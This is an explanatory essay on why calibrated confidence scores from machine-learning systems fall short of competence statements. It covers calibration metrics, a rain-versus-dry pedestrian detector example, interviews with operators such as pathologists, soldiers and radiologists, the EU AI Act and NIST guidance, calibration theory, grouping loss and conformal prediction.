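# Why calibrated confidence scores fall short as statements of machine competence

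## What a confidence score says and what a competence statement says

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning system gives as the probability that one of its outputs is correct. Image classifiers, medical risk models and chatbots can all produce such scores, and engineers use them to decide which outputs a human should check. A competence statement is a claim about where a system works. It specifies a task, the conditions covered, the performance to expect under those conditions and the experience that supports this expectation. It also lists known failure regions, which are describable sets of situations where the system fails much more often than it does on average. The operator, who decides whether, where and under what supervision to use the system, may want either or both.

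People easily mistake a confidence score for a competence statement, because a good score looks like self-knowledge. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes a US government program that assigns codes to injury reports, and comments on how well its probabilities match its accuracy: "It mostly knows what it doesn't know." The remark is fair for that program, but the knowledge is narrow. The program gives a probability for a report's code once the report has arrived, and that number doesn't show a manager which kinds of report the program codes badly.

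### Scores and calibration

Confidence scores can be computed in several ways, so a model's confidence is always its confidence by a particular method. A classifier normally computes a probability for every possible label, and the largest is its score. Language models allow more choice. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compare three methods: asking the model in a follow-up how likely its answer is to be right; having it judge the answer true or false and taking the probability it assigns to "true"; and sampling 16 answers to the same question and calculating the share that agree. In their main experiment, the first two methods put nearly every score at an extreme, while the third spread the scores over the whole range.

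A score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy of the outputs that receive it. In symbols, for every value p that the system gives out,

P(correct | score = p) = p

where the bar stands for "given that". Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, has the plainest example: ten outputs all carry a score of 0.7, seven of them are right, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten. A single output can't show anything of the sort. It is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 misses by 0.3 or by 0.7. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of predictions, as Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, puts it, and carries no claim about any one of them.

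The formula also leaves something out. A probability needs a population of cases to range over, and the same scores may stop being calibrated when the population changes. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the population into their definition: a predictor is calibrated under a particular distribution of cases, never calibrated full stop. Matta and colleagues make the point with a rather brutal proof. Keep only the questions that the model got wrong, and every score above zero is too high. No operator could pick out that subset in advance, so the proof alone should not worry anyone much. What should worry an operator is that the same thing can happen in subsets that people can pick out, by topic or difficulty or weather. (Multicalibration, a stronger property, requires calibration inside each of many named groups.)

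Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. Gopalan and Hu note that one may say 60% and the other 30% without contradiction, because each forecaster has grouped that day with a different set of other days.

### Measuring the error, and the ranking

Real scores are seldom perfectly calibrated, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The most common one is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the outputs into bins by score, compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct outputs there, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

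ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means that scores differ from accuracy by five percentage points on average. The choice of bins affects the result, which makes studies harder to compare because some authors use ten bins and others use fifteen or twenty.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each output i it takes the score p_i, subtracts y_i (1 for a correct output, 0 for a wrong one), squares the difference and averages over all N outputs:

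Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 four-option questions and had each model return an answer with a probability from 0 to 100. Anyone who guesses at random and reports 25% every time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The best two scored 0.103. A model can lower its Brier score by being right more often as well as by giving better probabilities, so the ranking does not measure calibration alone.

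Lane sets out the standard way to pull the mixture apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, measures error. It is the mean squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the outputs given that score, so it is zero for a calibrated system. Resolution is the spread of those accuracies around the overall accuracy, and it is higher when the scores better separate outputs that are likely to be correct from doubtful ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often outputs are correct overall.

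Resolution is closely related to discrimination, which is how well scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the experiment by Matta and colleagues, scores based on agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.825, while scores from asking the model for a confidence number and from having it judge its own answer both stayed below 0.6.

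Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A system that gives every output the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites this case as its reason for reporting both measures. *Calibration*, a paper on predictive algorithms in medicine, describes risk estimates that are too high for all patients alike. Such estimates are unreliable but can still rank patients well.

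### Acceptance thresholds

The most common use of a score is to compare it with an acceptance threshold, above which an output is used without human review. In the injury survey that Measure describes, a panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to establish the true codes. The agency then tried every threshold from 0 to 100%, taking the computer's code above the threshold and the human coder's code below it, to find the one with the best overall quality. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, the program assigned 26% of the same survey's occupation codes in 2014 and 89% in 2023. Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the program on it, which is sensible because a threshold that suited the old reports may not suit new ones.

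Where someone can put a price on mistakes, arithmetic can replace the search. Suppose that a wrong output costs C_e if nobody catches it and that a human review costs C_r. Accepting an output with a calibrated score p then costs (1 − p) × C_e on average, which is less than the cost of a review whenever

p > 1 − C_r / C_e

If a review costs 1 dollar and an error costs 20 dollars, the threshold is 0.95. Brom proves that no other rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost. But an operator may know something that the score does not reflect, and a rule that also uses that knowledge could have a lower expected cost.

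### What goes into a competence statement

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines a competence statement by the process that produces it rather than by a formula. An evaluator compares the outcomes of a system's actions in some context with a standard, such as an expected delivery time or a rate of successful deliveries, and the statement is the result of that comparison. The context includes the hardware, the surroundings and variables such as traffic and temperature.

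Their running example is a self-driving doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. One statement about it is roughly that, with this software and on this road network, the truck can safely avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, while the ground sensors that track the gang are between 0 and 30 °C. A dispatcher can check each of those limits before the truck leaves. But the statement is incomplete because it gives neither the success rate that "safely" stands for nor the number of runs behind the claim.

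A full competence statement starts with the task, including the variant of it, because small changes to a task can matter a great deal or not at all. Israelsen and colleagues observe that a truck able to deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies just as well. It may not meet an added demand to save fuel or avoid potholes if the designers never allowed for it. The statement then gives the conditions, which are features of the situation that an operator can check without seeing the system's output, such as rain, darkness, or the language of a text. The performance figure must apply to those conditions and use a stated measure. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) gives a model requirement for a simulated self-driving vehicle, which is that in sunshine it must detect 99% of obstacles early enough to avoid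 them. "99% accurate" would be a much weaker claim, since a detection that comes too late to avoid the obstacle might still count as accurate.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made claims of this kind a research goal in 2019 with its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. DARPA's *CAML* page explains that learning systems of the time could not communicate how complete their training was for a task or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

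A competence statement should include the amount of experience behind it, as an example from DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) shows. A rider has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in such weather and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done so fewer than 100 times. A rider who saw only the percentages would not know that choosing the higher accuracy figure means choosing the car with less experience.

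A confidence score reported without a count of trials may not be based on any trials. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) built a robot that estimates its chance of completing an instruction. The robot assumes 0.5 for any elementary action it has never performed. An operator would see the same 0.5 for an action that the robot had completed in 50 of 100 trials.

The next parts of a competence statement are the failure regions and a recommended action. In Planer and Sierchio's work, a monitoring program may link darkness to errors in the vehicle's estimate of its distance from an embankment. When the program predicts that the vehicle will miss the operator's requirement, it suggests an alternative. The recommendation is the part most open to dispute because it depends on what the operator stands to lose and what other options there are.

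### The two compared

| | Confidence score | Competence statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One output | A set of situations |
| When it is available | After an input has arrived | Before use, with updates during and after |
| Vocabulary | A number between 0 and 1 | Words for tasks and conditions, with numbers attached |
| Population assumed | The cases on which someone checked calibration, seldom shown beside the score | The cases tested under each named condition |
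| Action it supports | Use this output or send it to a person | Choose a system, a time and place, and a level of supervision |

The row on timing needs some qualification. Frasca and colleagues distinguish a robot's assessments before a task, when people are deciding what it should do; during the task, when they want to know about progress and deviations from the plan; and afterwards, when they want to learn from what happened. A number can be part of the assessment at each stage. Their robot stores a success probability of 0.9 for a short dance, along with the conditions that its arms are down and its head is straight at the start and that it stays standing throughout. This record is available before any input arrives, and because it includes the conditions, it looks more like a small competence statement than a confidence score.

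*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) cautions that an assessment made before a long or complex task can quickly become outdated, and that a person relying on it may unintentionally push the robot beyond its limits. A confidence score is at least current, since the system computes a new one for each input.

A confidence score is easier for software to use, while a competence statement is easier for a person to plan with. Software can compare a score with a threshold thousands of times a second and multiply it by a loss, but a decision based on "poor in heavy rain" is much harder to automate. A person can check "poor in heavy rain" against a weather forecast, but has no forecast of when the system will give scores of 0.55.

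### A detector in dry weather and in rain

Suppose a car has a detector that judges whether a scene contains a pedestrian. Its developers test it on 900 dry scenes and 100 rainy ones. It is right in 891 of the dry scenes (99%) and 55 of the rainy ones (55%), or 946 of the 1,000 scenes overall.

Suppose the detector gives every output the same score, 0.946. The share of correct outputs on the test scenes is exactly 0.946, so the detector is perfectly calibrated on them and its ECE is zero. On a rainy night, however, its accuracy is 55%, nearly 40 percentage points below the score. An acceptance threshold of 0.9 gives no protection, because every output passes it, including the 45 wrong ones in every 100 rainy scenes. The calibration result is correct for the test population, which was nine-tenths dry, but the scenes on a rainy night come from a different population.

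This constant score is a feeble one, and it would be unfair to judge all scores by it. So let the detector give 0.99 in dry scenes and 0.55 in rainy ones. It is still perfectly calibrated, and the ECE is still zero, which means that the ECE cannot tell the useful score from the useless one. Other measures can:

| | Same score everywhere | 0.99 when dry, 0.55 in rain |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
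| Brier score | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Wrong outputs accepted at a threshold of 0.9 | 54 of 1,000 | 9 of 900 |

The Brier score improves entirely through resolution, since reliability is zero in both columns and uncertainty is the same. The new score also stays calibrated when every scene is rainy. With the threshold at 0.9, the car keeps its dry-weather outputs and hands each rainy image to a person. A two-valued score could do little more to help someone decide whether to trust the output for a particular image.

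A planner who has to choose tonight's vehicle at four in the afternoon, however, has no scores to look at, because the car has not taken any of tonight's pictures. The planner has a forecast of rain and a report that the detector is perfectly calibrated, but nothing in the report connects the two. If the planner sends the car out, the scores will work exactly as designed, and the car will ask for help with every image. Even then, a run of scores at 0.55 would not show that rain is the cause. Glare or a dirty lens might produce the same scores, and each would need a different remedy.

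The planner could have used a statement like this: "The system judges whether a pedestrian is in the scene. It was correct in 99% of 900 dry test scenes and 55% of 100 rainy ones. In rain, send another vehicle or keep a driver at the wheel." It uses the same 1,000 tests as the scores. The developers would only have had to record the weather with each result and report dry and rainy scenes separately. They could even have drafted the statement from the scores by noticing that the low ones came with rain, but someone would still have had to think to check the weather.

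The statement also has gaps. It rests on 100 rainy scenes, so sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 45% and 65%. "Rain" covers drizzle and cloudburst, and the detector might work well in one and fail in the other, in which case 55% is another average over a mixed population. The statement gives the same 55% for every wet street, whereas a score with finer gradations than this detector's could distinguish a pedestrian under a street lamp from a shape behind a streaming windscreen.

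## What operators ask to know before and during use

Operators ask for both confidence scores and the information in competence statements, but usually at different times. A radiologist reading an X-ray likes to see a score beside each finding. Someone deciding whether to adopt a system, or where to send it tomorrow, wants to know its purpose, its record in similar situations and the cases it handles badly. The evidence comes from a few surveys and from interview studies with at most a few dozen people, so it is much more reliable on which questions people have than on how common each question is.

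### The questions DARPA posed

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a DARPA briefing for research teams that hoped to join the programme of that name, lists six questions that learning systems leave their users with. Users want to know why the system chose an action and why it rejected the alternatives, which situations it handles well and which it handles badly, when they can rely on it, and how they can fix its mistakes. A confidence score with an acceptance threshold partly answers the question about trust, but it doesn't show which situations lead to success or failure.

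Jiangying Zhou, who managed the later CAML programme, posed three more questions in DARPA's 2019 announcement. Under what conditions should people let the machine do its job? Under what conditions should they supervise it? Which machine, or combination of machines, is best for the task? People have to answer all three before the machine produces any output to score. But both lists reflect what a research agency thinks users want, and interviews offer a check on that.

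### Choosing a system

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for individual predictions. They wanted to know at the outset the assistant's strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its medical point of view. They compared this with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade severely, for instance, can allow for that.

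*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same group then wrote training materials for the assistant to try to answer these questions. They found that standard figures such as precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) were little help. Pathologists could not turn these figures into a rule for when to rely on the assistant, partly because they had no such figures for themselves. The pathologists preferred a question framed around their own judgement: if I think this cancer is grade group 2, how likely is it that I am grading too high, and how likely is it that the model is?

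The engineers had compared the model with general pathologists and found it especially good at telling grade group 1 from the more serious group 2. The training materials therefore advised users who were unsure between the two to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was group 1. In feedback after the study, this advice stood out as the most useful part of the training. It includes a situation, a strength and an action, so it is nearly a small competence statement, although it also depends on the assistant's output.

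Other requests were harder to meet. Pathologists wanted to know how the model handled difficult material, such as crushed tissue. The team could not say, because its annotators had labelled cancer grades but not these subtypes, and more expert labels would be expensive. The team added them only after the model's improvement had slowed and the engineers wanted to find its errors.

Clinicians in the Netherlands asked for similar things. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026). The clinicians wanted to compare their own patients with those in the training data, so they asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. One wondered whether a model trained only on N1 patients would suit an N2 patient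 (the codes describe how far a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes). Another pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

Mingels and colleagues also describe what can happen when users don't know what a tool is for. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Others used it to help choose the primary treatment, and the recommendations were inadequate. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for its intended patients would not have made it suitable for that task.

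*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* lists questions for clinicians to ask about any tool, including which types of case it systematically misclassifies and how common the disease was in the tests. The second question matters because the share of positive results that are right depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool detects 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its positive results are right, but that falls to about 8% where one patient in a hundred has it.

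Confidence scores can help a buyer only after a trial run on the buyer's own cases. If the scores are calibrated on those cases, their average equals the accuracy, so the buyer could calculate the accuracy without labelling anything. But checking that the scores are calibrated requires labels.

### Planning a mission

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, surveyed soldiers, most of them American, at exercises and online. One questionnaire asked 22 soldiers what confidence a system would have to report before they acted on its output. They required at least 60%, and the average was between 70 and 80%. In free-text answers, soldiers demanded at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for civilians and friendly forces. These figures can be consistent, because if scores are calibrated, the outputs above a 75%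 threshold are right at least 75% of the time, and perhaps much more often.

The soldiers also wanted more than a score. They asked for success and failure rates in similar missions, safe and maximum ranges, and the results of tests run in adverse conditions by people with no stake in the outcome. Those who would make the decisions most wanted to try the system themselves in many different scenarios, and after that to hear from soldiers who had done so.

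A planner also needs to know what the system will never report. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists questions for organisations that use drone swarms in disasters, including what the system is not designed to detect and who decided this. Confidence scores can't answer these questions because they are attached to outputs, and a drone that cannot detect people under rubble produces no output about them to score. Another question on the list is what the swarm will keep doing if it loses its link to the operator. The answer is a fact about the swarm's design, not a prediction with a probability of being correct.

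Scores from past missions can help with planning, although a mission's own scores come too late. If the records include the weather, terrain and task, a planner can average the scores from missions similar to the planned one or, better, count how many of their outputs were correct. The result is the performance figure in a competence statement.

### Supervising a system at work

Once a system is running, people do ask for scores. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays for four years. The radiologists considered a heatmap (a coloured overlay showing where the software suspects a problem) and a confidence level for each finding essential. Several said they read the film, form a diagnosis, consult the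 software and then look again wherever the two disagree. A score suits this routine because it helps them decide how hard to look.

One radiologist trusted the system more when it showed confidence levels but also wanted to know "the range of what it's good and not good at". Another mentioned tuberculosis, for which radiologists normally need the patient's history, so software that has only the film may mislead them by labeling something as tuberculosis. One of the AI experts warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap points to the right place. The interviewers had asked about heatmaps and confidence information by name, which may partly explain why both were so prominent in the answers.

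Military researchers had earlier tried to work out everything that a supervisor's display should show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model has three corresponding levels of information about a machine:

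- Level 1 covers its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints that it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of those predictions.

An operator does not always need all three levels, and one in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Level 3 includes the machine's limitations and past performance as well as its confidence score. Chen and colleagues recommend that displays also show how reliability depends on context, for example when an unmanned vehicle tends to be unreliable on a certain terrain.

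They also describe a display for someone in charge of several vehicles. The size of each icon shows how soon that vehicle could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the mission. An operator can then see why the machine suggested a vehicle other than the nearest one. The model is based on theory and earlier experiments. It is meant to help operators trust the machine appropriately, which may well mean trusting it less.

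Remote operators of automated cars have to know when to hand control back. The feedback that shaped the prototype in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, included complaints about the lack of an all-round view and uncertainty about when the car could take over again. A confidence score for the current scene might help a little, but the operator mainly wants to know whether the car can handle the next stretch of road, which it may not have seen yet.

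In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) asked nine drone pilots, five of them from the Royal Air Force, to recall one flight in which they had intervened and one in which the system had. Three had stepped in to avoid bad weather, and three others had noticed a fault in the aircraft that the system had not yet reported. A confidence score can't warn of a fault if the software that computes it has no sign that anything is wrong. The pilots said more about working out the cause when the system had raised the alarm. They needed to know the cause before they could choose a response, and a low score would not have identified it.

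### Reviewing afterwards

In one of Gunning's proposed test problems, an operator directs a simulated aircraft through a series of missions, studies an explanation of its behaviour in an after-action review and then decides which future tasks to delegate. Records that contain only outputs and scores make it difficult for the review to inform that decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* asks whether a system logs its outputs, actions, overrides and reasons, and whether the log is for debugging, training, incident review or evidence.

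Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong found that radiologists considered a way to report errors necessary. Nipple shadows, bones and heart monitor leads repeatedly caused false alarms, which the radiologists recognised easily and wanted to mark with a click or two. AI experts valued more detailed feedback about the type of error, its location in the body and its cause.

Stored scores are useful at this stage. Once reviewers know which outputs were right, they can recompute the calibration to see whether it has drifted. They can also look for wrong outputs with high scores, though someone still has to examine the films to find out what those outputs have in common.

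### What written rules require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and describe the training and test data. These items make up a large part of a competence statement. Article 13 does not require a confidence score for each output, but it requires information that helps users interpret outputs.

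A provider that has never tested its system in the rain has fewer known circumstances to list, and it would benefit from that ignorance if the duty did not also cover "foreseeable" ones. The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

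In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations document the limits of a system's knowledge, how people should use and oversee its outputs, and how far its performance can be expected to generalise beyond the conditions it was developed in. Someone planning for a rainy night would look for that last item, but the framework doesn't specify a minimum number of trials or a list of conditions.

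Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, before either text appeared, as short documents to accompany trained models. A card lists intended and out-of-scope uses, and reports performance separately for the groups of people, instruments and environments that might affect it. As proposed, model cards are the closest of the three to a competence statement.

Mingels and colleagues showed each person they interviewed three documents about the same model: a model card, a Model Facts sheet (a similar document for clinicians that borrows from summaries of a drug's benefits and risks) and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which is a reporting standard for academic papers. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts sheet most, but the sheet lacked the size of the training data and the criteria for including patients, which the checklist had. Everyone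 saw the documents in the same order, which could have affected the ranking.

Participants also disagreed about how a system should handle patients outside its scope. AI experts complained that developers write the limitations sections too vaguely, and thought it safest for the software to refuse these patients. Some clinicians objected. One wanted to leave the decision to the clinician, noting that some people in their 60s function like someone over 70 or even 80, while some 72-year-olds do better than their age suggests. An easily checked limit, such as age, may be a poor proxy for whatever makes the system fail.

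### What interviews cannot show

Many of these answers concern systems that the respondents had never used. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), nine experts imagined being remote operators in charge of a fleet and worked out what they would do at each step. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend that future surveys follow hands-on use, to rely less on soldiers' speculation. The samples may also be unrepresentative. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and interviewed eight, who were perhaps more interested in AI than the rest. UAH's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says* describes interviews with 47 active-duty military students. It concludes that the findings apply across the branches of the armed forces because a test found no significant differences, but a test with 47 people could easily miss real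 differences.

People may also be unable to say what they need. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers asked hospital clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model, but the clinicians could not say, even with mock-ups. So the developers showed them predictions for real infants, always after the treatment decision. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the model put the risk at 1%, and one asked whether she could see what the model had seen.

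The developers responded with a graph of the estimated risk in every five-second stretch of video. Clinicians used it to find the suspicious passages, watched them again and compared the model's estimates with their own judgement. This counts in favour of scores, because the graph is just a series of probabilities and it met a need that nobody had managed to put into words. The developers, who had expected requests for technical explanations, concluded that clinicians trusted the model because of the graph, though nine infants are too few to show whether that trust was justified.

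Operators who ask for information may still not use it well. Some of the clinicians who told Mingels and colleagues that they wanted clear warnings also expected people to ignore pop-ups and forget disclaimers. Confidence scores can be misused too. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which high displayed confidence raised clinicians' trust and led them to rely on the system too much.

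## What calibration guarantees about averages and about groups

Calibration constrains only the average over cases that share a score, so even a forecaster who knows nothing about tomorrow can satisfy it. Mathematicians have worked out what it takes to extend the guarantee to groups of cases. Their results go some way towards a statement of competence, provided that somebody chooses the groups.

### Calibration without knowledge

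The simplest calibrated forecaster looks up how often it rains and announces that figure, the base rate, every day. It is perfectly calibrated, like the system that gives every output the same score. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) point out in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that there are infinitely many calibrated predictors.

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, and the other always announces 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. *Calibration*, a 2011 review by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, describes a forecaster who announces 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because it always rains after a 90% forecast and never after a 10% forecast. But the Brier score is only 0.01,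 and anyone who followed the forecasts would carry an umbrella on exactly the right days. An operator choosing by calibration alone would prefer the forecaster who always announces 50% to this one.

That forecaster has to know the base rate, but in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses. In the strategy that *U-Calibration* (2023) describes, Nature sends a dry day whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and rain otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who can randomise wins, because Nature has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast will be drawn.

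The proof in *Calibration* starts from an easier game. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and the number of days is fixed, so each side has finitely many strategies. The forecaster's loss is the mean squared gap between each forecast and the share of rainy days among the days that received it. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices but not their outcomes. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over a long run, the share of rainy days among those given a particular forecast will be close to that forecast, and the expected loss will be at most 1/k.

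By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, knowing the opponent's randomised strategy in advance brings no advantage if both sides play optimally. So the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that keeps the expected loss to 1/k whatever the weather does, even without knowing the weather's strategy in advance. Given enough days, a larger k makes this loss arbitrarily small. The strategy uses only the record of past weather and forecasts, so the forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology.

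A forecaster without knowledge can also pass stricter calibration tests. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on even days and on odd days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. A tester could check those days separately, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster without knowledge can pass any countable list of such rules for choosing which days to check. Sandroni proved the same for every test that gives a result in finite time and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

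Some tests avoid this problem. The review describes one by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each of several forecasters is calibrated given what the others predicted. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing it. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that runs quickly and that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers.

Calibrated models may still be informative. The forecaster in the theorem adjusts after seeing each outcome, which a classifier with fixed weights cannot do. A Brier score would also distinguish the base-rate forecaster from a better one. But calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge about particular cases, let alone about where a system works.

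### What a shared score can hide

Calibration leaves out a quantity that researchers can define exactly and partly measure. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let S be the score. C is the share of events among all cases with that score, and Q is the true probability for the individual case, given everything in the input. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

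E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first part, the calibration loss, is the reliability term of the earlier decomposition. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same score. The last is the irreducible loss, which remains even for someone who knows every true probability. (Grouping loss and irreducible loss together equal uncertainty minus resolution.)

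*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer model that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of two equally sized subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Among 100 such patients, 50 in the first subgroup and 10 in the second would have cancer.

The score is 0.4 away from the true probability for every one of these patients, so the grouping loss is 0.4², or 0.16. The irreducible loss is zero in the first subgroup and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the second, which averages 0.08. The Brier score is therefore 0.24, and two-thirds of it comes from giving both subgroups the same score, which a calibration check would not detect.

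Grouping loss is hard to measure on real data because nobody can observe Q. Each patient provides only one outcome, cancer or no cancer. But any split of the cases into groups gives a lower bound on the loss. The pedestrian detector scores every scene 0.946, but it is right in 99% of dry scenes and 55% of rainy ones. Its score is therefore off by 0.044 in dry scenes, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and by 0.396 in rainy ones. The grouping loss is at least 0.9 × 0.044² + 0.1 × 0.396², or about 0.017. Splitting the rainy scenes again, say by glare, could raise the bound but not lower it.

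Perez-Lebel and colleagues automated the search for such splits. They sorted outputs into bins by score and, within each bin, used half the data to grow a decision tree that separated regions with different accuracy. They then measured each region's accuracy on the other half. Their lower bound is the variation in accuracy between regions, corrected for sampling noise and bin width. The trees divided the network's representation of the input, taken from its second-to-last layer, rather than using labels such as "rain".

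They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet test images. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of the same kinds of object. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. A vision transformer with slightly better accuracy had a lower estimated grouping loss, so networks with similar accuracy can differ in grouping loss.

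The pattern was the same for BART, a language model they fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. They found evidence of grouping loss on five topics the model had not been trained on, but not on the original five. Modern language models are far more capable than BART, so this result is weak evidence of how large the problem is today.

Recalibration did not help because it replaces each score with a better one, for instance every 0.9 with 0.7. Two images with the same score before recalibration will still have the same score afterwards, even if one is a photograph and the other a tattoo.

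The loss was small on familiar material, as far as this method could detect, and larger on unfamiliar material. That is the most worrying result for an operator, because unfamiliar material is where a warning would be most useful. When the researchers looked at the images, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it showed, and an operator could check either of those without seeing the output. But the software had only found regions in a space of numbers, and people had to look at the images to name them.

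### Guarantees for every case

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) explains why a method generally cannot guarantee reliability for each individual case. Such a guarantee would prevent a good average from hiding an unreliable subgroup. The paper studies prediction intervals, such as a doctor's statement that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. An interval "covers" a patient if the actual result falls inside it.

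Split conformal prediction is an easy way to give ranges that contain the true value for 95% of patients on average. It fits a model to some of the past patients and measures the model's errors on the others. With 99 patients held out, it takes the 95th smallest error and extends each new prediction by that amount in both directions. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution, as long as new patients come from the same population as the old ones. But the ranges could miss the true value for every patient under 25 and the guarantee would still hold, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

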